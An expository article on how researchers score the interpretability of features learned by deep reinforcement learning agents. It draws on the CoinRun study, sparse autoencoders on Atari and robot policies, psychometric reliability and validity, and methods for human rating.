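# Measuring how interpretable the learned representations of deep reinforcement learning agents are

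## What a score of interpretability is meant to measure

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to act in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot. The trained system, called an agent, turns what it observes into a pattern of internal activity, then turns that activity into an action. The pattern comes from training rather than from a designer, and to a person inspecting the network it looks like a long list of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for, and a score of interpretability is meant to measure how well a person can understand them. A human judge may assign the score by looking at examples, or a program may compute it. Both kinds of score are difficult to define because researchers use the word "interpretability" for several properties, and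 an agent can have one of them without the others.

### An agent that plays CoinRun

At each time step, an agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. It is trained to maximize its total reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory lesson on the subject, distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world, from the observation, which may leave things out. The agent chooses actions using its policy, $\pi(a \mid o)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$.

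The running example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a seed number, so researchers can train one agent on a hundred levels and another on a practically endless supply, then test both on new levels.

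In 2020 researchers trained a small network on CoinRun for about two billion time steps and then took it apart. It sees one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels at a time and has no memory. A still image does not show motion, so the game paints two small squares into the top left corner, and their shades give the character's horizontal and vertical speed. The horizontal one is white when the character runs right at full speed. The network puts out a probability for each of nine actions, plus an estimate of future reward that researchers call the value function:

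$$V(o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, o\Big], \qquad \gamma = 0.999.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now, and the discount $\gamma$ makes later reward count for less. If the coin gives a reward of 1, the value is the chance of getting it, discounted by the time it takes. An agent certain to reach the coin in 100 steps has a value of about 0.90, and one certain to reach it in 500 steps has a value of about 0.61.

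The hidden layers lie between the image and these outputs. A representation is the pattern of activations in those layers for a given observation or history. A feature is a part of a representation that a researcher chooses to score. It may be a channel (one of the parallel maps that a layer computes over the image), a direction (a weighted mix of channels), a cluster, or a unit of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active units out of many. This definition of a feature is a working one. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the inner mechanisms of networks, that there is still no satisfying formal definition. A concept is something a person can name, such as "coin", that a feature may stand for.

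### Four properties under one name

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many papers call their models interpretable without saying which of the word's many senses they mean. The confusion persists. The requirements for image models listed in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) have different names but overlapping meanings. It helps to distinguish four properties of an agent's features, as one feature of the CoinRun network shows.

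This feature is a direction in the third convolutional layer that responds strongly to coins. For each position on the screen, the researchers picked the observation that activated the feature most there. Coins filled the right half of the resulting picture, but in the top left corner the feature also responded strongly to the velocity square when the square was white.

Coherence is how far the situations that activate a feature share one recognisable meaning. Suppose a feature activates both when a coin is in view and when the agent is running fast to the right. A judge who sees only a few top-scoring patches, all of them coins, will call the feature coherent, while one who sees the position-by-position picture will find two unrelated things in it and may well give it a lower score. A more generous judge might decide that both are good signs in this game and name the feature "about to succeed".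 The score can therefore change with the display even when the feature stays the same.

Concept match is how well a feature's activity predicts a concept whose true value the researcher knows. For example, the concept could be "a coin is on the screen" and the prediction could be the feature's highest activation anywhere in the image. Any frame in which the character runs right at full speed with no coin on the screen could then be a false alarm, because the velocity square in the corner can also activate the feature. The researcher can prevent these false alarms by reading the feature only in the right half of the screen. Later layers of the network may be able to do the same, since coins never appear on the left and the velocity square is always in its corner.

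A feature's causal role is the effect that changing it has on the agent's outputs or behaviour. A feature could respond only to coins and still have no effect on any action. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish explaining what makes a component activate from explaining what happens downstream, and say that a good description includes both. Deleting the coin direction from the activations removes the response to coins but also some of the network's information about its own speed, so if the agent then plays worse, either loss could be the cause.

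Usefulness is how much knowing a feature's meaning improves a person's performance on a task. In the CoinRun recordings, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step. The researchers traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, which the network had mistaken for a coin. A person who knows that the network detects coins can explain that error, but someone who thinks the feature responds only to coins could misread a frame in which the character is just running fast. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) describes such tasks, most often predicting what the model will do in a new case, as the usual human-centred way to measure interpretability.

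People can understand a model better without making better use of it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on this with 3,800 people, using simple price models rather than agents. Participants guessed apartment prices with the help of a model that used two inputs or eight, and whose formula was either visible or hidden. The model's predictions were identical in every condition. People who saw the two-input formula were best at anticipating these predictions, but they did not follow the good ones any more closely. In the first experiment, people who could see a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments. This difference essentially disappeared when the experimenters later drew attention to those apartments, which suggests that the visible formula had overloaded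 people with information. A score of usefulness therefore means little unless it specifies the task.

### Reliability and validity

Researchers cannot measure interpretability directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat it as a latent property, which researchers must infer from related things they can observe. A designer can change things that influence it, such as the number of inputs, and an experimenter can measure things that it influences, such as how well people predict the model. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that interpretability also comes in degrees and depends on who is interpreting the model. For example, a chess concept that is clear to a grandmaster may mean nothing to other people.

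*Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (2022) distinguishes measures that are effects of interpretability from measures that are causes of it. The time people take to simulate a model is an effect, since it rises when a neural network replaces a decision tree. The depth of the tree is a cause, since changing it changes interpretability. Ratings of a feature are effects. Sparsity, meaning how rarely a feature is active, is a supposed cause, so a score built on it depends on the theory that sparse features are easier to understand. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that theory, at least once training pushes hard for sparsity.

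Psychologists have faced the same problem with intelligence and personality, and researchers have borrowed their two tests of a measurement. Reliability is how far a score stays the same when somebody repeats the measurement with other raters, seeds or samples. The usual model writes an observed score as $X = T + E$, a true score plus random error. If the error is independent of the true score, then

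$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2},$$

the share of the variation between features that is real. The correlation between two repeated measurements estimates it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, apply this to scores for features of language models. They run the same score twice, compare it across subsets of the data, and check whether human raters agree, and they take 0.9 as the minimum for the first two checks. An agent adds another source of variation, because two training runs that differ only in their random seed can end in different networks.

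Validity is how well a score measures the property its users say it measures. High reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity, according to the standard doctrine summarized in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025). A program that counts bright pixels in the top patches would give the same answer every time but would be a very poor measure of coherence. The evidence for validity is indirect because nobody can look up the true answer. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that evaluators of AI systems have paid little attention to validity, and it sets out the usual kinds of evidence. A score should cover the whole property, not just the part that is easy to measure. It should agree with an outside criterion if there is one. It should also correlate with other measures of the same property but not with measures of unrelated ones.

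Noise limits how strongly two interpretability scores can correlate. If their errors are independent, the correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the maximum is about 0.69, even if both scores measure the same thing. A weak correlation between human and automated scores may therefore mean that the scores measure different properties, or only that one of them is noisy.

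Li and colleagues can mostly discount noise, because they discarded the scores that failed their reliability checks before comparing the rest. They worked mainly on one layer of a small language model, Pythia-70M. Their "faithfulness" scores measure a feature's causal role by how much the model's output changes when they disturb the feature, and their "readability" scores measure something close to coherence. Faithfulness scores correlated at around 0.5 with one another but at only 0.0 to 0.3 with readability scores. Even within coherence, the coherence of the inputs that activate a feature correlated only weakly (below 0.15) with the coherence of the words it promotes. This is decent evidence that coherence and causal role are separate properties in language models, and a reason to measure both in agents.

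Scoring a representation also differs from scoring a whole policy, which means estimating how easily a person could follow the rule from input to action. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, score policies without human subjects. They trained roughly 40,000 simple policies (linear rules, decision trees, small networks) to imitate expert networks on control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. They then "unfolded" policies into plain sequential Python and measured how long the program took to choose an action and how many bytes it filled. Both figures are stand-ins for simulatability, a person's ability to work through the computation. Without unfolding, policies of one class got nearly the same score whatever their size. Even with unfolding, the ranking depended on which measure was used. Trees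 did better than networks on time, because a tree uses a single path per decision. But a network could do better on size than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because size counts every branch of the tree, and a reader of the whole policy has to get through them all. Kohler and colleagues checked these results against the conclusions of older user studies. Their Atari policies received lists of objects instead of pixels, so their measurements did not cover the work of turning pixels into something like "coin", which is what a score of a representation is about.

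### Why agents are harder to score than image classifiers

Much of the toolkit for scoring features comes from image classifiers, networks that name the object in a photograph. A classifier's output doesn't change which images it is tested on, but an agent's actions affect which data it sees next, as Liu stresses in the course notes *0. RL Basics*. In CoinRun, the character runs from left to right and the camera keeps it in the centre, so ordinary play never puts a coin in the left half of the screen and can't show how the coin feature responds to one there. The trained agent fails only about one level in 200, so the sample also contains few of the moments before a fatal mistake, which an auditor would care about most. Because the data depends on the agent, it is also hard to compare two agents. If each plays for itself, the judge sees different situations for each, and if both are given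 the same recording, at least one is scored on play that is not its own.

CoinRun also has only a handful of objects, and the game draws each in much the same way every time. The network can therefore rely on shortcuts, such as a small arrangement of coloured pixels that happens to occur only on coins. Examples from normal play cannot show whether a feature detects coins or just a yellow curve beside a wall, and a feature that detects the curve will look coherent until a background tile activates it. With image classifiers, researchers can avoid this problem by synthesising an image that activates a feature as strongly as possible. On the CoinRun network, that technique produced featureless clouds of colour for every layer after the first.

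Some of an agent's features may represent things that are not visible in the current image. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, a feature might stand for "this box will move left". Whether that is true depends on what the agent does later, so a researcher has to let the game run to find out. If the policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, the answer may differ in a second run from the same position.

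Labels are also scarce, since a game's code may show where the coin is but not what the agent is planning. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) note that there are no ground-truth explanations to check an interpretation against, so they call for reliable metrics and standard evaluation protocols. Human judges could be used instead, but *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* describes user studies as costly, open to bias and hard to scale.

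### What the scores are for

One use is auditing. Poupart and colleagues want to find biases that an agent has picked up from accidental correlations in training, and to edit the policy without retraining it. An auditor needs evidence of causal role above all, because a well-named feature with no influence on behaviour is falsely reassuring. Averages are also of little help, because even if 90 out of 100 features are clear, the problem might be in the other ten.

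Researchers who compare training methods can use average scores, but they need scores that are reproducible across training runs. Cobbe and colleagues found that CoinRun agents overfit substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and that standard remedies such as dropout (switching off random units during training) narrowed the gap in performance between familiar and new levels. They repeated their main experiment five times, with new training sets each time. Researchers testing whether the same remedies make a representation easier to understand need similar repetition, or they could mistake a chance result from one random seed for an effect of the method.

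Researchers also use scores to test general claims. The best known claim about agents is the diversity hypothesis, the 2020 conjecture that interpretable features arise if and only if training is diverse enough at the same level of abstraction. Its proposers tested it with their own ratings of CoinRun features. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but draws each object from a few fixed pictures, so the conjecture predicts interpretable features for objects but not for textures. Whether this prediction holds may depend on which property "interpretable" refers to. More varied levels could make features look more coherent without making their influence on the agent's actions any easier to determine.

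## Extracting features from an agent and showing them to a judge

To score an agent's features, researchers must first choose which units of the network count as features and what to show the judge for each one. Either choice can change the score a great deal for the same agent. For example, two people rating the same CoinRun network could reach opposite conclusions if one rates a few well-chosen directions and the other rates every channel.

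### From single channels to directions

The simplest unit to score is a single channel. The third convolutional layer of the CoinRun network has 32 channels. They need no extraction and are the same for anyone who opens the network. But a network can represent more concepts than it has channels by spreading each concept over several channels, which researchers call superposition. A judge who looks at one channel may then see a mix of concepts, even if some weighted combination of channels responds only to coins.

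Non-negative matrix factorisation is one way to look for such mixes. The CoinRun researchers sampled a few thousand observations from the agent's play and collected the layer's activations in a matrix $X$, with one row for each position in each observation and one column for each channel. The method approximates $X$ by the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

$$X \approx WH, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}_{\ge 0}^{N \times K}, \quad H \in \mathbb{R}_{\ge 0}^{K \times C}.$$

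Here $N$ is the number of rows, $C$ the number of channels and $K$ the number of directions the researcher asks for. An invented example with four positions and three channels shows what comes out:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\4&2&0\\0&1&3\\2&2&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the first two rows of $X$ come from coins, the third from a buzzsaw (one of the game's obstacles) and the fourth from a spot where the two overlap. The middle channel responds in all four rows, so it looks incoherent on its own. The rows of $H$ give each object its own direction, $(2,1,0)$ for coins and $(0,1,3)$ for buzzsaws, and $W$ records how much of each is present at each position.

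The method did less on the real network, where most directions were close to a single channel, so the factorisation mainly picked channels and barely mixed them. It also doesn't use information about where on the screen a row came from, which is why the coin direction could include the velocity square. The researchers labelled sixteen directions by hand. One was labelled "coin", but another was labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", one label ended in a question mark, and many of the directions corresponded to the edges of walls and platforms.

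### Directions that matter to the value function

A layer may respond to the edge of a wall without the response making any difference to the agent's outputs. To find responses that do make a difference, the researchers applied the same factorisation to attributions, which divide one output of the network among the activations of a hidden layer. Write the value function as $V(o) = F(a)$, where $a$ holds the layer's activations for observation $o$ and $F$ is the rest of the network. The obvious attribution multiplies each activation by the gradient of $F$ at $a$, but this fails where the output has levelled off. If $F(a) = \min(a, 1)$ and $a = 2$, the gradient is zero, so the activation gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. The method of integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from zero to $a$ instead:

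$$\mathrm{IG}(a) = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(a) = F(a) - F(0),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the whole output. The CoinRun researchers approximated the integral with ten points along the line. Attributions can be negative, since a buzzsaw lowers the predicted chance of success, and the factorisation cannot handle negative numbers. They therefore separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows.

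Using attributions instead of plain activations changed the features considerably. With four directions, the attributions gave a buzzsaw, a coin, an enemy moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. The first four directions from plain activations were a short wall, the velocity square or the left edge of the screen, a long wall, and the left end of a platform. Both sets come from the same layer of the same network, but a judge would probably prefer the features from attributions.

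Ratings of attribution-based features reflect more than coherence, because the method has already filtered the features by their influence on the value function. It could miss a feature that affects only the choice of action. The attributions are also sometimes odd. In one observation, the buzzsaw direction had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. The researchers' best guess was that the network divides credit arbitrarily among correlated features. If the end of a level always shows both a coin and a long wall, and seeing it should raise the value by 2%, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. In unusual frames, such as one where the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, much of the attribution often lay outside all the extracted directions, so rating the extracted features doesn't cover it.

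### How selection raises a score

The researchers worked almost entirely on the third of the five convolutional layers, because they found interpretable features much harder to identify in the others. Earlier layers seemed to hold memorised arrangements of colours, and later ones held mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. The researchers had deliberately used five convolutional layers instead of twelve, which gathered the object detectors into one layer. Otherwise the detectors would have been spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable features. For the ratings behind the diversity hypothesis, they took eight directions per network, whose five convolutional layers have 144 channels in total.

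Selection like this can double a score. Suppose a judge finds 90% of the eight most salient directions clear, but would find only 30% of the layer's other 24 clear. The reported score is 90%, but the average for the layer is 45%, and including the other four layers would probably lower it further. The reported score is a fair measure of the clarity of the features that matter most to the value function in the layer where features are clearest, but it is a poor estimate of how much of the agent a person can understand.

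If researchers treat every agent the same way, a selected score can still be useful for comparing agents. But the third layer stood out in a network trained on practically unlimited levels. An agent trained on 100 levels might have its clearest features in another layer, in which case using the third would lower its score. Researchers could choose the layer separately for each agent, using different observations from those the judges see. They could also have judges rate a random sample of units from every layer, which would be more tedious but give a score for the whole network.

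### Sparse autoencoders

Matrix factorisation usually gives a handful of directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder gives thousands. For an activation vector $h$ with $d$ entries, a common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns $h$ into a code $z$ with $m$ entries, one per unit, and $m$ is usually several times $d$. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per active unit, the column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, in the amount $z_i$. Training adjusts the weights to make the error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$ small. Another version leaves out TopK and adds a penalty for activity:

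$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^m z_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2.$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer units active. Neither objective measures whether the units are meaningful. The hope is that if only a few units reconstruct each activation, each unit will represent one recognisable thing.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, added a further term that trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores from $z$. Their agent played the Game of Hidden Rules, in which it had to sort shapes into four buckets under a rule it could discover only by trying moves. The added term favours units that carry information about actions, so finding that the units match actions is less surprising than it would be for an ordinary autoencoder. They also scored groups of units, grouping for each concept every unit that was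 active with the concept present in at least 80% of its activations. Whenever the agent used a given bucket, at least one unit in that bucket's group was active. But when any unit in such a group was active, the agent was using that bucket only 51% of the time on average, because false alarms from different units accumulated across the group.

Recent work on robots, mostly on vision-language-action models, shows how much results depend on the choice of unit. These models turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The two most common in this work, OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from reward, so they are only loosely comparable to the CoinRun agent. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, fixed a list of concepts such as "bowl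 grasped" and counted how many had a matching unit on held-out recordings. In $\pi_{0.5}$, autoencoder units matched 42 to 53 concepts per simulated task, while the network's own coordinates matched only 13 to 16. The autoencoder had four times as many units, so it had more chances to match, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. But on a physical robot, at the first step of the part of $\pi_{0.5}$ that generates actions, the coordinates matched four concepts per task and the autoencoder units matched none.

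Researchers also have to decide which activation vectors to feed the autoencoder. A vision-language-action model has one for each image patch, word and part of the coming action. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, averaged all the vectors of a frame into one. By Ahmed and colleagues' account, Swann's team classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 on OpenVLA. The team took the rest to be memorised, meaning active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low counts to the averaging and to feature names that nobody had tested on new episodes. They report many general features from an autoencoder trained on every vector separately, but they also changed the test of generality, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes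 from averaging. Swann and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on small datasets increases memorisation, while larger datasets promote general features, roughly as the diversity hypothesis predicts.

An autoencoder can also rebuild activations almost perfectly and still lose information the agent needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced OpenVLA's activations with the rebuilt ones while the robot was working. At layer 16, the autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the success rate fell from 68% to zero. They suggest that small errors push OpenVLA's actions into the wrong one of 256 discrete bins, and that these mistakes compound. With $\pi_{0.5}$, whose actions are continuous, the success rate stayed above 95% at every layer they tried. A judge could therefore find every unit of the OpenVLA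 autoencoder clear even though the units leave out information the robot needs.

### Units that never activate

In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie applied sparse autoencoders to deep Q-networks, which learn from reward. A deep Q-network estimates the future reward of each possible action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. DuPlessie trained 24 of these networks on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, with average scores from 358 to 2,411 points, and then had each play another 20,000 games to supply activations. Each autoencoder took as input the 512 activations just before the action estimates and had 2,048 units, of which 50 could be active at once.

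In a sample of 2,500 games, roughly 70% to 85% of the autoencoders' units were "dead", meaning they never activated. Seventeen of the 24 autoencoders had fewer live units than the layer's 512 neurons. DuPlessie cites 10% to 50% dead units for language models, a range that also includes units that activate extremely rarely.

Dead units also make the live ones active more often, on average. Exactly 50 units are active on every frame, so the average unit is active on $50/2048$, or 2.4%, of frames. If 80% are dead, the 50 active units all come from the remaining 410 or so, and the average live unit is active on 12% of frames. DuPlessie considers units active on more than about 10% of frames, or fewer than about 0.1%, unlikely to be interpretable. However, a few units that are active very often can raise the average, and many of the live units did fall between those limits.

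DuPlessie inspected several features by hand, checking which frames activated each one and how it affected the choice of action. Because the autoencoder sits right before the output, that effect is a fixed pattern scaled by the feature's activation. DuPlessie found that most of the features with a suitable activation frequency were interpretable, but "a large minority" were not. Feature 748, for example, was most active when the player was leaving the bottom right corner after collecting a power-up, and it discouraged moving down or right. These are one person's judgements of a few features, and they combine coherence with causal role, so they can't be used to estimate the share of features that are interpretable.

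The number of live units was also related to how well the agents played. Networks whose autoencoders had very few or very many live units tended to score worst, and a curve fitted to the counts explained about a third of the variation in score ($R^2 = 0.332$, $p = 0.015$). DuPlessie speculates that a moderate count may reflect the number of features needed to play the game. This result comes from 24 networks and one game, so it needs further testing before the count can be used to measure agents.

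Dead units can make a score almost arbitrary. Suppose 400 of 2,048 units are live and a judge finds 300 of them clear. The score is 75% of live units but only 15% of all units. If a researcher doubles the size of the autoencoder and all the new units are dead, the score for all units halves, although nothing in the agent has changed. Dead units result largely from how the researcher built the autoencoder, so they should not count as unclear features of the agent. Leaving them out without comment is also misleading, because it hides how many units are dead. A sensible report would give the score for live units, the number of live units, and the number of games checked for activations, since some units that look dead would activate in a larger sample.

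The results of Jin and colleagues show how unstable the count is. In OpenVLA, 94% of the autoencoder's units were live at the first layer but only 3% at layer 16, even though training included a term meant to revive dead units. In the main part of $\pi_{0.5}$, nearly all units were live. But the OpenVLA autoencoders had 32,768 units and those for $\pi_{0.5}$ had 2,048, so layer 16 of OpenVLA had about 1,000 live units, half as many as in $\pi_{0.5}$, although the percentage of live units was about a thirtieth as high.

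Inactive units in the agent's own layers, unlike those in an autoencoder, are a property of the agent. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026, *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*) and DuPlessie score autoencoder units, but Norton (2026, *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*) counted the agent's active neurons directly. Agents that learned Pong on top of random, untrained convolutional layers used as few as one to three of the 64 neurons in the next layer, while agents with trainable convolutional layers used 55 to 64. Removing the active neurons reduced play to the level of random moves. Any score for such an agent should be reported with the number of active neurons it is based on.

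### What the judge looks at

Once the units are chosen, a judge usually sees the examples that activate each one most strongly. In CoinRun, the researchers found the observations and positions where a direction was most active, limited how many could come from the same position, and cut out the image patch around each one. The position-by-position picture that revealed the coin feature's response to the velocity square also showed where a feature responded weakly, because the researchers made those places transparent.

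Gradient ascent makes a new image by starting with random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels in whatever direction increases the activation. On the CoinRun network, it produced clouds of colour. To fix this, the researchers shifted the image by larger and smaller amounts between steps, penalised extreme colours, and tried other objectives and other directions. They also retrained the network on randomly generated object pictures, added noise to its images, and briefly tried training it on images designed to fool it. None of this noticeably improved the results. They think the network's visual shortcuts respond unpredictably to anything but ordinary game images. A judge shown the clouds would call every feature incoherent, including ones that pick out coins quite well on real frames.

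Top examples have the opposite weakness. They tend to make a feature look more interpretable than it is, because they show only its strongest activations, and weaker ones often occur in much more varied situations. Ahmed and colleagues deal with this by including activation strength in a feature's name. They try four thresholds, from any activation up to 30% of the maximum, and accept a name if the concept is present at least 90% of the time when the feature exceeds the threshold. But the feature needs to exceed the threshold in only 5% of the cases where the concept is present. A unit named "bowl grasped" could therefore be a reliable sign of a grasp when it is active, yet miss 19 out of 20 grasps.

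A few top examples can also fail to show a feature's second meaning. DuPlessie's feature 63 was active on 0.56% of frames, mostly when the player was heading for a power-up in the top right corner. Less often, it was active when the player was about to eat a ghost, and it then affected the choice of action differently. A judge shown only the common case would have no reason to suspect a second meaning. The autoencoder had well over a thousand unused units, although double meanings are usually attributed to having too few units.

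Small patches also remove context. DuPlessie's earlier *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, a study of a single network, describes a feature that was active only as the player lost its last life, wherever on the screen this happened. Patches cropped around the player would have shown different parts of the maze, and a judge might have seen no pattern.

### Clips instead of frames

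The CoinRun researchers deliberately used a network without memory so that they would not have to show several frames at once. A recurrent agent carries information from one step to the next, so its activations depend on the current observation and on everything before it: $h_t = g(o_t, h_{t-1})$. The same frame can then activate a feature in one game and not in another. A judge who sees only single frames may call the feature incoherent when it is tracking something that happened ten steps earlier. The judge therefore needs a clip that includes the earlier steps, and if the feature represents a plan, the clip also has to continue past the activation.

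Tan and colleagues' sorting agent is not recurrent, but it reads up to eight of its previous attempts, which raises the same problem. One unit was active when the agent put a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode. In the 64 strongest examples, these moves succeeded only about half the time, which fits an agent testing a guess before it knows the rule. On a single board the same moves look like a rule about circles, so a judge also needs to see when in the episode each move came and whether it succeeded.

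Rogers and colleagues used each feature's activation to choose where clips begin and end. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten household tasks and trained a 2,048-unit autoencoder on the model's first layer. For each feature, they took the 30 runs with the highest average activation over any 40 steps and checked how often the robot had succeeded. They then cut each clip around the largest sustained rise in activation, with 15 steps of context on either side. A vision-language model described what the clips had in common, and they had a second model predict from the description alone which new clips would activate the feature.

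The descriptions worked fairly well on average. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judging model scored 0.76 with the correct descriptions and 0.58 with descriptions swapped between features. Results varied widely between individual features. With the description of feature 850, the judge scored 0.42, worse than guessing, but it scored about 0.95 on the same clips with a swapped description. The description of feature 132, about placing a book in a caddy, scored 0.97, but a swapped one scored 0.92, so the description was accurate but not specific. Each of these scores is based on only 24 clips. Feature 480 seemed to mark a stalled grasp in two tasks and a mug held near a microwave in another, so even a good description may hold for only one task.

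Three of the four features most strongly linked to failure had all their top runs in one task, putting two moka pots on a stove, where the robot succeeded only 12% of the time. A feature that only responded to the pots would have about four successes in its top 30 runs. These three each had one, which is a small difference given that they were selected as the most extreme of 2,048 features. Feature 480 is better evidence of a link to failure, because the 29 failures in its top 30 runs came from four tasks.

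Jin and colleagues choose moments before they look at any feature. They find points where the robot arm's path changes, group similar ones into events, and save a strip of five frames and a short clip for each. They then look for features whose activation spikes or switches at those events. This avoids choosing moments by a feature's own activations, which could make the feature look more interpretable than it is, but it misses events that leave the arm's path unchanged, such as an object slipping from the gripper. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) instead reports the share of episodes in which a feature appears, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strong it is. These figures help to separate memorised features from ones that react to the present or anticipate what comes next, which a single frame can't do.

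Clips can also mislead. OpenVLA sees only the current frame and the instruction, so it cannot observe movement directly. One feature description in Rogers and colleagues says that the arm moves right from the stove towards the handle of a moka pot. The clips may well show this movement, but the feature can respond only to the arm's position in each frame. A judge who watches them may therefore credit a memoryless policy with tracking movement when it has only recognised a pose.

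## Human ratings of how coherent a feature is

After judges look at a feature's patches or clips, researchers usually ask them to assess its coherence in one of four ways: a yes/no or graded judgement, a five-point scale, an odd-one-out test, or a name in the judge's own words. The best-documented recent examples come from image and text models. For agents, the main evidence is still the CoinRun study of 2020, in which two researchers rated the features of 14 agents and published their scores for each one.

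### Four ways to ask a judge

A yes/no judgement is quick and gives a percentage that is easy to report, but each judge has to decide how coherent a feature must be to get a yes. Two people can agree that the CoinRun coin feature also responds to the velocity square and still give different answers, because one of them thinks "mostly coins" is good enough. Clear instructions help judges apply the same standard. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of language-model agents that play the board game Diplomacy, raters had to answer no if a description helped them "only a little". That question is about usefulness rather than coherence. The instructions gave "Token appears at end of sentences" as an example of an unhelpful description, but a feature that fits it would be coherent.

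A five-point scale lets people rate a feature as partly coherent. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) used one in *CFM* to evaluate a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units, trained on the activations of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. For each question, five crowd workers saw the five images that activated a unit most, with the responsible regions highlighted, and rated how consistent they were from 1 ("not consistent") to 5 ("completely consistent"). They rated more than half of the units mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of the answers were at least "somewhat consistent".

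The CoinRun researchers scored the most salient features, whereas Wittenmayer and colleagues drew equal numbers of units from five bands, from rarely to often active. Rarely active units scored slightly higher for coherence, probably because a broad concept turns up in more varied images than a narrow one. This effect could distort a comparison between two agents. If one agent's features are active less often, they may look more coherent only because each covers a narrower set of situations.

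The odd-one-out test doesn't ask for an opinion at all. The judge sees four examples, three that activate the same feature and one intruder, and has to pick the intruder. Someone who guesses will be right 25% of the time. If a judge either recognises the intruder, with probability $p$, or guesses, the expected accuracy $a$ is

$$a = p + \frac{1-p}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

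An accuracy of 70% therefore corresponds to recognising the intruder 60% of the time, and an accuracy of 35% to only 13%.

In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on text classifiers. They compared four methods of extracting concepts on seven datasets, including film reviews and news articles, with 20 concepts per method. Accuracy ranged from 35% to 90%, and their own method came first on every dataset. But three people judged each concept, so each accuracy comes from only 60 answers, and on two datasets their method won by a single answer. The lowest accuracy, 21 right out of 60, is hard to tell apart from guessing, which would get about 15 right.

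The result also depends on the choice of intruder. In CoinRun, a buzzsaw among three coins is easy to spot, but the right end of a platform among three left ends is much harder, even if the feature for left ends is just as coherent. People can also find the intruder for the wrong reason, for example because three patches come from the edge of the screen and the fourth from the middle. Researchers who compare agents this way would need to choose intruders by the same rule for each agent and take them from the same part of the screen as the other patches.

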